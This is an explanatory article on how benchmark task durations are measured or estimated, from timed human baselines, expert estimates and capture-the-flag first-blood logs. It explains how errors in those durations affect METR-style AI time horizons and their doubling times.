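# Estimating how long benchmark tasks take people, and what errors in those times do to AI time horizons

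## What a task duration is and how it becomes a time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons are calculated from task durations, the human working times that evaluators assign to each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems). Evaluators get these durations by timing people, reading competition records, or asking specialists or a language model for estimates. A time horizon can be no more accurate than the durations used to calculate it.

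METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, brought the measure into wide use in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Kwa, West and colleagues computed horizons for models going back to GPT-2 and plotted them against the models' release dates. They credit the underlying idea to earlier writing by Richard Ngo, but other evaluators have copied their version, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

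### Why evaluators use human time

Benchmark results are usually reported as the percentage of tasks solved. This works well enough for comparing two models on the same tasks in the same year, but poorly for comparisons over longer periods. Kwa and colleagues give several reasons: benchmark tasks are often artificial, designers often pick them because current models fail at them, and each new benchmark saturates (the best models solve nearly all of it) faster than the one before. A percentage on one benchmark also can't be converted into a percentage on another. GPT-2 scores zero on a hard benchmark from 2025, and a 2025 model gets a perfect score on an easy one from 2019, so we can't use either benchmark to measure how far apart the two models are.

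The time a task takes a person puts very different tasks on one scale. A multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds, while rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes about eight hours. An evaluator can place tasks on this scale without running any model, so the scale doesn't change as models improve.

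A time horizon is useful only if the time a task takes people is related to its difficulty for models. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate of the models they tested falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, with an R² of about 0.8 (human time accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in success). This relation is strong, but it is a statistical tendency across many tasks, and two tasks with the same duration can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

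Most benchmarks don't include task durations, because their designers can score a model by checking its answers without having a person do the tasks. Adding durations later means finding people with the right skills, giving them the same environment as the model, and paying for failed attempts as well as successful ones. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts on its longer tasks, only 286 succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, is a partial exception because it includes annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take, though nobody was timed making the fixes.

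### From durations to a horizon

METR first assigns each task a duration, t. When several people have completed the task, t is the geometric mean of their times, which is an average on the logarithmic scale. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour and the ordinary mean is 75 minutes.

The evaluator then runs the model on every task several times, using a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR now makes six, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, the evaluator counts a run as a success when its score reaches a threshold chosen to represent human performance.

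Next comes the fit. The evaluator looks for the curve that best describes how the model's success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log H − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of duration t, log is the natural logarithm, and H and b are the two numbers to be estimated. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how sharply the probability of success falls around H, with a larger b giving a steeper drop. Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such curves, finds the H and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of its family's size. Sixteen variants of one problem therefore count as much in total as four tasks that have no variants.

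The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p. For 80%, the odds p/(1 − p) are four to one, so the horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between about 0.8 and 1.

A small example with invented results shows what the fit does. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at each of six tasks.

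| Task duration | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 100% | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 8 | 100% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 63% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 75% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 6% |

With equal weights, the best-fitting curve has H at about 73 minutes and b at about 1.05, which puts the 80% horizon at about 20 minutes. No task in the set takes 73 minutes. The value is interpolated between the one-hour task, which the model usually completes, and the four-hour task, which it usually fails. The model also did worse on the 15-minute task than on the one-hour task. A curve that can only fall cannot reproduce that, so it passes above the 15-minute result and below the one-hour result. The one-minute task adds almost no information except that H is well above a minute.

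Repeating this for many models gives an H for each, and the last step is to fit a straight line to log H against release date. If a model released a year before the example model had a horizon of 18 minutes, the newer model's 73 minutes would be about two doublings, for a doubling time of about six months. With more than two models, the line is a least-squares fit, log H = α + β × date, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by β. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, and 95% of the results fell between 166 and 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon. If the sampled tasks happen to be hard, all the models' horizons fall together, which shifts the line down but changes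 its slope little.

The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, but differs in how it sets difficulty. In an exam, the statistician estimates how hard each question is from the results of the people who took it. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human duration, and estimates only the model's ability. This choice assumes, among other things, that the durations are right. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the analysis treats each human time as precisely known.

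The other is that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a longer task is hardly any harder for a model. A modest gain in ability can therefore raise a horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than the standard ones. The standard fit still has some use, but how much progress a tenfold rise in the horizon represents depends on where the rise starts.

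### The task suites and their durations

METR's tasks come from three suites. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single-step tasks from a software developer's work, each of which takes a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote it so that the plot of time horizons could include models from before 2023, such as GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 2025 paper used 97 HCAST tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours.

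RE-Bench has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, all with a duration of eight hours. Unlike with the other tasks, METR fixed the time first and then set the threshold for success, using the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The uncertainty about human performance is therefore in the threshold rather than the duration.

The other two suites that recur in this literature test hacking. Many security benchmarks take their tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which teams race to solve security puzzles. A CTF challenge might be a website with a hidden flaw, a program to reverse-engineer or a badly designed cipher. The organizers hide a secret string, the flag, in each challenge, and a team that recovers it submits it to a scoreboard, which checks it automatically and records the time. Benchmark designers therefore get tasks, a scoring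 rule and a log of human solving times. Cybench, which researchers at Stanford released in 2024, contains 40 challenges from four such competitions, each with the time that the fastest team needed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, maintains its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a single skill, such as finding a vulnerability, rather than the many steps of breaking into a whole network.

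Across these suites and others like them, durations come from four sources:

- A timed baseline is a recorded attempt by a person at the task, with its time and outcome. METR calls the people who make these attempts baseliners, and hires them from among working professionals.
- A competition log gives the first-blood time, the time until any team first submitted the correct flag. Cybench's term for it is first solve time.
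- An expert estimate is a specialist's judgment of how long the task would take, with nobody timed.
- A model-assisted estimate is a duration that a language model proposes, with or without a person to review it.

These are different quantities, even when all are in minutes. A first-blood time is how long the fastest team took, out of what may be hundreds, while a geometric mean of baselines reflects how long a typical successful professional takes. A single published curve often mixes them. For example, in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues had timed baselines for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for 21 more, which all came from HCAST.

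The share of long tasks with estimated durations has since grown. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that it had timed people on only 5 of those 31; the rest have estimated durations. This hardly affects a weak model's horizon, because its 50% point lies among short tasks that people have been timed on. The strongest models now have their 50% point among the long tasks, so their horizons depend mostly on estimates.

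### How to read a horizon

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. METR rejects the most common misreading, that it is how long an AI system can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may need far less than eight hours for the work. Running overnight does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. An evaluator also cannot make a long task by combining short ones, because METR considers a thousand one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times.

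A model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. In the example above, the model completed a four-hour task twice, and its horizon was still 73 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's figures, is therefore wrong to introduce the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete, although it goes on to set out the correct method. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may also succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR found this pattern when it tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

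The human in the definition is skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who already knows the code would often be much faster. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and security problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found quite different horizons in other fields.

METR's January 2026 table lists a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (interval 117 to 480). These values predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its fit that had affected its measurements. Regularization is a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

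The choice of suite also affects these numbers. When METR changed suites, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. The newer models mostly gained and the older ones lost, so the trend steepened. METR gives a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, or 89 days on the new suite counting from 2024. A doubling time should therefore be reported with its suite and starting year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes a doubling every four months to METR's original plot. The doubling time for that plot was seven months, and four months is close to the rate since 2023 on the later suite.

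METR has since changed its tasks again. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America describes the additions as more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. All the horizons quoted here predate that change.

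## Choosing whose time counts and timing people at work

The person who wrote a program may need five minutes to fix a bug that would take a newcomer an hour and a half. Before timing anyone, an evaluator has to decide which of these people a task's duration should describe, whether to count time when nobody is working, and whether people may use AI tools. Some of these decisions change durations several-fold, and if every duration in a suite doubles, every model's horizon doubles too.

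### The reference person

METR chose skilled newcomers as its reference. Most of the baseliners it hires went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience.

Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than ordinary software engineers, which shortens the durations. In a later note on the method's limits, METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still. The spread among baseliners gives a rough idea of how much the choice of person matters. In March, METR (2026) compared successful times on tasks that several people had completed. It estimated that about 80% of single times fall within a factor of three of the task's true duration, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time. If times scatter like this, the fastest of four people needs a little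 under half the typical time, so using the best of four times would roughly halve every horizon. That would be a legitimate choice, but the results would not be comparable with METR's figures.

Evaluators can measure a task's length in hours of labor or in elapsed time. METR counts labor, so when Kwa and colleagues write about one-month tasks, they mean about 167 working hours, not the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month. For teams, labor can exceed elapsed time. Five people who solve a puzzle together in two hours have spent ten hours of labor. Evaluators also have to decide whether to stop the clock while someone waits for a program to finish or reads the instructions.

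METR's rules on AI tools differ between suites. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which the baseliner had used AI tools against the rules, but RE-Bench's baseliners had access to such tools. Forbidding them makes sense because, if people could use the latest AI assistant, durations would fall whenever it improved, and a model's horizon could shrink even though the model had not changed. But the more programmers rely on these tools in their jobs, the less an unaided time reflects how long the work takes them in practice.

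### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity in a small experiment on METR's own software. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or change) from an internal code repository and split one in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers, who look after the code, took to resolve them, and had outside baseliners attempt the same work. Maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's. A change scored 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes before they could accept it, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

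Only four pieces of work have a time from both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 |

Kwa and colleagues put the slowdown at 5 to 18 times. Four pairs from one repository are too few to give a more precise figure, and the maintainers' times are so round that a task recorded as five minutes could have taken four or seven. The contractor on issue 8 never produced an acceptable change, so a newcomer probably needs more than 113 minutes for it. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

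The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences vary much less than the ratios do, which suggests that newcomers spend a roughly fixed amount of time learning an unfamiliar codebase, though the sample is too small to be sure. An extra 80 minutes would make a five-minute job take 17 times as long, but an eight-hour job only a sixth longer. Dividing a long horizon by ten or so to convert it into a maintainer's time would therefore be a mistake.

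Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. Issue 11, for example, required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer could write them in five minutes, but no model completed the task in about 30 runs. These results support METR's choice of newcomers, though the contractors and the models had trouble for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the repository used. The models had this knowledge but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. All three models date from 2024, and newcomers' times may not predict the performance of a model that handles large codebases better.

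METR tries to avoid the problem by choosing self-contained tasks that require little context, but it expects that its durations still overestimate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in a regular job.

### How METR times people

HCAST baseliners work in the same environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. For the 2025 paper, the environment was Vivaria, METR's open-source platform for running agents. If a task has a graded score, METR gives the baseliner a target score and uses the same target to judge whether a model's run succeeds. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio and reviewed the recordings by hand to prevent cheating.

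Baseliners were told to finish as quickly as possible, and METR paid them a bonus for completing a task and another for completing it faster than other baseliners. It paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that, under this scheme, a baseliner who saw that a task would take all day could expect to earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving on to another task. The eight-hour limit probably also helps explain why METR has so few timings for longer tasks.

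Many attempts failed. By one count in the 2025 paper, people succeeded in 51% of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and by another, in about 62% of roughly 460. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, because METR couldn't always match baseliners with suitable tasks. Others gave up for no clear reason, even on tasks that seemed within their abilities, and may have been bored or interrupted.

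Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A ten-minute HCAST task may therefore contain only a few minutes of problem-solving. This overhead matters much less on a task of several hours.

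METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for SWAA's tasks, some of which take less than two seconds. For SWAA, METR's own employees did the tasks in a purpose-built web application, which started the clock after they had read the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. HCAST's durations therefore include reading time that SWAA's largely leave out. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each fill-in task. People could choose only once on multiple-choice tasks, so that they couldn't succeed by guessing repeatedly. METR dropped any task that more than one person failed, which reduced the suite from 71 tasks to 66. Of the 249 attempts that the 2025 paper used, 236 succeeded.

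RE-Bench's baseliners came from the same pool and worked under similar incentives, but METR gave them eight hours, asked for the best score they could get, and then derived the threshold for success from their scores. A baseliner who makes slow progress still provides a score, whereas on HCAST the same person might give up and provide no duration.

However, METR chose the eight-hour duration, and nobody measured how long people need to reach the threshold. If most people reach that score after four hours and then hardly improve, a model that matches them has done four hours' worth of work on a task counted as eight. Kwa and colleagues also note that the AI tools may have raised the human scores. That would raise the threshold without changing the duration, so models would succeed less often and their horizons would be lower. On HCAST, AI tools would also lower horizons, but by shortening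 the durations.

### Averaging the successful times

METR combines several attempts into one duration by taking the geometric mean of the successful ones. Baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so a few people take far longer than the rest and have a lot of influence on an ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

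According to METR, using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make durations about 25% longer. This agrees with the spread that METR measured. If times are log-normal, their natural logs have a standard deviation of 0.78, and each task has four successes, then the expected ordinary mean is exp(0.78²/2 × 3/4), or about 1.26, times the expected geometric mean. The choice of average is one of the smaller decisions in this section, but it can still mislead someone who compares two suites that use different averages.

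The number of attempts matters more for a single task. In their statistical study of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian report that tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 typically have about four attempts, some of which fail. If the errors of different baseliners are independent, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of successful times. With one success, the 80% range around the true duration is a factor of 2.7 in each direction, which METR rounds to three. Two successes reduce the factor to 2.0 and four to about 1.65, but getting it below 1.3 would take fifteen.

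Collecting more attempts doesn't reduce errors that baseliners share. If everyone in the pool is new to the codebase, the average of a hundred attempts is still a newcomer's time. How people are assigned to tasks can cause a similar problem. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If so, the hard tasks were timed on more capable people, and their times are too short relative to those of easy tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed.

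### What to do with failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of its durations. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in four, and the third gives up after eight. METR would use the geometric mean of the two successes, which is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. But the third person worked for eight hours without finishing, which is surprising if the task usually takes about three.

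Statisticians call the third attempt censored, because we know only that this person would have needed more than eight hours. Survival analysis can use such partial information. It was developed for problems like estimating how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study.

The simplest version assumes that a person who is still working is equally likely to finish in any given minute, however long they have been at it. Completion times then follow an exponential distribution with some mean θ. A success at time t contributes (1/θ) × exp(−t/θ) to the likelihood of the data, and an attempt abandoned at time t contributes exp(−t/θ), the probability of not having finished by then. For the three attempts, the likelihood is

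(1/θ²) × exp(−(2 + 4 + 8)/θ)

This is largest when θ is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, which is 14/2 = 7 hours. The median time, by which half of all people would have finished, is 7 × ln 2, or about 4.9 hours.

The median is the better figure to compare with METR's rule, because the geometric mean of log-normal times estimates their median. The exponential distribution also describes METR's data poorly. Assuming log-normal times with METR's standard deviation of 0.78 instead gives a median of about 4.7 hours.

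METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a simpler correction, dividing the duration by the human success rate, because a person who succeeds two times out of three needs one and a half attempts on average. In the example this gives 2.8 ÷ (2/3), or 4.2 hours.

| Rule | Duration in the example |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes (METR's rule) | 2.8 hours |
| Ordinary mean of successes | 3.0 hours |
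| Geometric mean divided by success rate | 4.2 hours |
| Survival estimate, log-normal, median | 4.7 hours |
| Survival estimate, exponential, median | 4.9 hours |
| Survival estimate, exponential, mean | 7.0 hours |

The survival estimates depend heavily on when the third person quits. If they had quit after half an hour, the log-normal median would be 2.9 hours, almost the same as METR's figure, because an attempt that short provides very little information about a task that takes hours. Dividing by the success rate ignores when the person quit, so it still gives 4.2 hours.

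Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for dropping failures. They had far too few attempts to estimate how the chance of success rises with time on each task, and they wanted to exclude failures unrelated to the task's difficulty for a model, such as those of people who got bored or left to earn a bonus elsewhere. The survival estimates above assume that the person who quit after eight hours was as likely to finish soon as anyone else still working. If that person had the wrong expertise for the task, the attempt has little to do with how long a qualified professional needs.

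The objection to this rule is that it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and Kwa and colleagues largely accept this. On their longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and the successful people are likely to be the faster ones. If exactly the slower half failed, then with METR's spread, the geometric mean of the remaining times would be about 54% of the true median. There would be no such error on easy tasks, where nearly everyone succeeds. Kwa and colleagues therefore have less confidence in the durations of long tasks, expect that these durations may be too short, and say that they may be underestimating models' progress as a result.

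When ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data with failed attempts included, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A correction of that size fits best if most failures reflect real difficulty. It should be smaller if, as METR thinks, many baseliners quit because of the pay scheme. Better data on why each person stopped would narrow the disagreement, since evaluators could then drop the irrelevant failures and treat the others as censored.

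In its 2025 comparison of different fields, METR divided task durations by people's success rate where it had one, but not for its own software and research tasks. People succeeded 72.36% of the time on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, so METR made all its durations 38% longer. For questions modeled on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, METR assumed success rates from 98% on the first question down to 10% on the last, which makes the last question's duration ten times as long. It left its own tasks uncorrected, arguing that many baseliners had failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Its comparisons between fields therefore mix two definitions of duration.

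### The human time horizon

The failed attempts also make it possible to measure the baseliners' time horizon the way a model's is measured. Kwa and colleagues scored each human attempt as a success or a failure, fitted the usual curve, and got a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. When METR first publicized the work, it gave a figure of around one hour.

Kwa and colleagues consider the horizon they measured for people artificially low, because so many gave up early for the reasons already described. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours, and someone with that long to work might be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take eight hours, which would give a much longer horizon. The scheme was designed to collect successful times, not to measure how often people succeed.

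Another difficulty is that the durations in this calculation come from the same people's successful attempts. If one person in four completes a task, taking an hour, the task has a duration of one hour and a human success rate of 25%. A survival estimate would give the task a longer duration, so the same 25% success rate would apply to a longer task and the human horizon would rise.

The baseliners' low horizon of 90 minutes makes comparisons between models and people unreliable. Kwa and colleagues wrote that, taken literally, it meant the best models would overtake humans in under seven months. Their paper gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, which is already longer. That doesn't show that o3 was better than a software professional, because the baseliners, unlike o3, had an incentive to abandon a long task for a quicker bonus.

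*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a critique of METR's method, argues for comparing models with actual human reliability at each task length. A fixed 50% or 80% success rate has no particular connection to how reliable people are, and it is unclear what horizon would count as human level. Under the proposed measure, a model reaches human level when it is at least as reliable as people on tasks of every length. This standard is more meaningful, particularly for long tasks that skilled people often fail. But it requires human success rates that reflect ability, which METR's scheme didn't produce. To use it, an evaluator would have to pay people for persistence and record why they stopped.

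### How many tasks have timings

People had timed most tasks in the original suite. The 2025 paper reports 21 tasks with only an estimated time, and METR's later comparison of fields reports about 24. Most SWAA tasks take a few seconds and are easy to time, so including them overstates coverage of the tasks that matter most today. Without SWAA, about a fifth of the original tasks had only an estimate.

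The share of tasks with measured human times fell in the larger suite of January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of its 228 tasks have no usable timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which needed measured task lengths for an economic model, could use only 96 of the 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. The other 66 tasks are 29% of 228, which matches Nguyen and Fithian's figure.

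| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 169 | 228 |
| Tasks with an estimated duration | 21 (12%) | 66 (29%) |
| Share estimated, without SWAA | 20% | 41% |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed | 6 | 5 |

METR thus more than doubled the number of long tasks while the number with human timings fell by one. Some shorter tasks also have estimated times. If 26 of the 66 estimated tasks take eight hours or more, the other 40 take less. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it changed suites, so a task with the same name may have a different duration in each version.

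The five long tasks with timings may not all have measured completion times. Time Horizon 1.1 contains five RE-Bench problems, whose duration is eight hours by design. If METR's count refers to these, then no HCAST task of eight hours or more has a timing. The original suite fits this explanation too, because METR counts six timed long tasks, and Kwa and colleagues mention six RE-Bench tasks in their appendix (though seven in the main text). But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives lengths of up to 18.5 hours in its summary of the measured tasks, which could not come from RE-Bench. Readers can check how well the long end is measured by looking at the individual tasks in METR's public data.

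According to METR, tasks lack timings either because nobody attempted them under timed conditions or because people tried and nobody succeeded. Failed attempts are evidence that a task is hard, and an evaluator who labels both kinds of task "estimated" loses that information. A task with an estimated duration may still have been completed by someone. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete every task in the original suite at least once to check that it was possible, but they excluded many of these runs from the timings because METR's staff had done them or the conditions had been different.

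The main obstacle to timing more tasks is the amount of human time required. Four successful timings of each of the 26 untimed long tasks would take at least 832 hours, a third of all the human time in the 2025 paper, even if nobody failed. Other evaluators also mix timed and estimated tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its cyber suite. METR considers the missing timings acceptable for measuring its long-run trend but acknowledges that a consistent error in the long tasks' times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

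The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues makes these counts out of date. Newsroom America writes that human testers' times set the difficulty of each task, which was not true of nearly a third of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. But the added tasks are longer, and longer tasks cost more to time, so there is no reason to assume that a larger proportion of long tasks now have human timings.

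## Taking durations from competition first-blood logs

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so evaluators look for existing times. For hacking tasks, they can copy them from the logs of capture-the-flag competitions at almost no cost. Some challenges go unsolved for most of a day, even with hundreds or thousands of teams competing. But a first-blood time records only when the fastest team finished. To estimate a skilled person's working time from it, an evaluator has to make assumptions about when that team started, how many of its members took part and how much faster it was than everyone else.

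### What a log holds

In the most common format, organizers publish a board of challenges and let teams tackle them in any order. For each correct flag, the log records the team, the challenge and the time. A challenge's first-blood time is the earliest of these times minus the time the challenge became available. Some organizers also run a bot that announces each first blood on Discord, a chat service.

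The scoreboard doesn't record when the team opened the challenge, how many members worked on it, what else they did in the meantime, or which tools they used.

The event that counts as first blood also differs between platforms. Hack The Box, which hosts hacking exercises and competitions online, releases practice machines with two first bloods each. User blood goes to the first person to gain a foothold on the machine, and root blood to the first to take full control of it. Krell (2026), in *The Death of the CTF*, a white paper for the security company Suzu Labs, collected both times for 423 machines. The difference between the two times is an unreliable measure of how long it takes to get from the foothold to full control, because different people often win the two races. On 37 of the machines, root blood came no later than user blood, typically because someone had found a route to full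 control that skipped the usual foothold.

### How Cybench got its times

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes the first solve times for its 40 challenges from competitions held from 2022 to 2024. Each competition published the data differently.

| Competition | Challenges | Teams | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved everything |
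| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic Discord announcements, minus each challenge's release time |
| Glacier, 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic Discord announcements, minus the start of the competition |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Guesses from the organizers' announcements |

The first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold difference, and Zhang and colleagues picked challenges so that the times would rise fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They preferred these times to the points that organizers assign to challenges, which other hacking benchmarks had used to gauge difficulty. Organizers set points by judgment before the competition, while first solve times are based on competitors' performance. Using the times also let Zhang and colleagues rank challenges from different competitions together.

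The 17 times from Hack The Box are only upper limits on the true first-blood times. Hack The Box's site showed when each team had solved each challenge but didn't list first bloods, so Zhang and colleagues copied the timestamps of eight teams by hand and took the earliest for each challenge. Another of the 4,493 teams could well have been faster on a given challenge, especially an easy one. Zhang and colleagues measured all 17 times from the start of the competition because they found no sign that the organizers had released challenges in waves.

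The two HKCert times are even less precise. For one challenge, the organizers announced 32 minutes into the competition that ten teams had solved it, and Cybench lists 32 minutes, although the first of those teams must have finished earlier. For the other, MOTP, the announcement came after 4 hours and 52 minutes. The organizers had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark without saying which ones were in it. Because the organizers had labeled MOTP easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it was in the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first, the right figure is 4 hours and 52 minutes, more than five times as long.

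Zhang and colleagues then ran eight models on the challenges. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of them in a single attempt without hints. Of the challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. No model solved a challenge with a longer time. When they split the challenges into guided steps, GPT-4o reached one listed at 52 minutes, but this was MOTP, so this longer maximum depended on the guess about waves.

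The sharp drop at 11 minutes is good evidence that first solve times rank challenges roughly by their difficulty for models. It doesn't show that a professional would need 11 minutes for the hardest challenge the models solved.

These scores are for 2024 models and don't show what current ones can do. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who was on one of the world's top ten teams until the end of 2025, reports that GPT-5.5 and its Pro version can solve memory-exploitation challenges from Hack The Box's hardest tier, Insane, from a single prompt. Exercises at that level take people far longer than 11 minutes. The median root blood in Krell's data is about five hours for Insane practice machines released between November 2022 and October 2025.

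### Delay, parallel work and labor

Suppose the log shows a first blood 7.5 hours after the start. That time includes the delay before the winning team opened the challenge and the time from then until it submitted the flag. The team works on the challenge only during the second part, and several members may share the work. All of the following would leave the same entry in the log.

| What the winning team did | Recorded time | Labor |
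|---|---|---|
| One member opened the challenge after 6.5 hours and solved it in an hour | 7.5 hours | 1 hour |
| One member worked on it from the start | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Four members worked on it together from the start | 7.5 hours | 30 hours |

The largest of these figures is 30 times the smallest, and the log contains no evidence for choosing among them. The actual labor can be lower still, because the recorded time may include sleep, meals and work on other challenges. The longest first-blood time in Cybench, nearly 25 hours, probably includes some of each unless the team worked in shifts.

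Logged solve times can include delays that have nothing to do with the challenge. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions in 2025. At a Hack The Box contest that March, the researcher responsible for Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. A challenge that took Claude five minutes of work would have appeared in the log at 37 minutes or later. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have finished 22nd rather than 30th out of 161 teams if it had started on time.

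Human teams may start a challenge late by choice. They tend to collect the easy points first, so a hard challenge may sit unopened for hours, and a team with no cryptography specialist may leave the ciphers until last. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that, at one competition, the median solve came 26 hours after the start two years ago and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026. According to the article, the drop shows when useful work happened and doesn't measure any gain in skill, because the challenges, the entrants and their tools had also changed.

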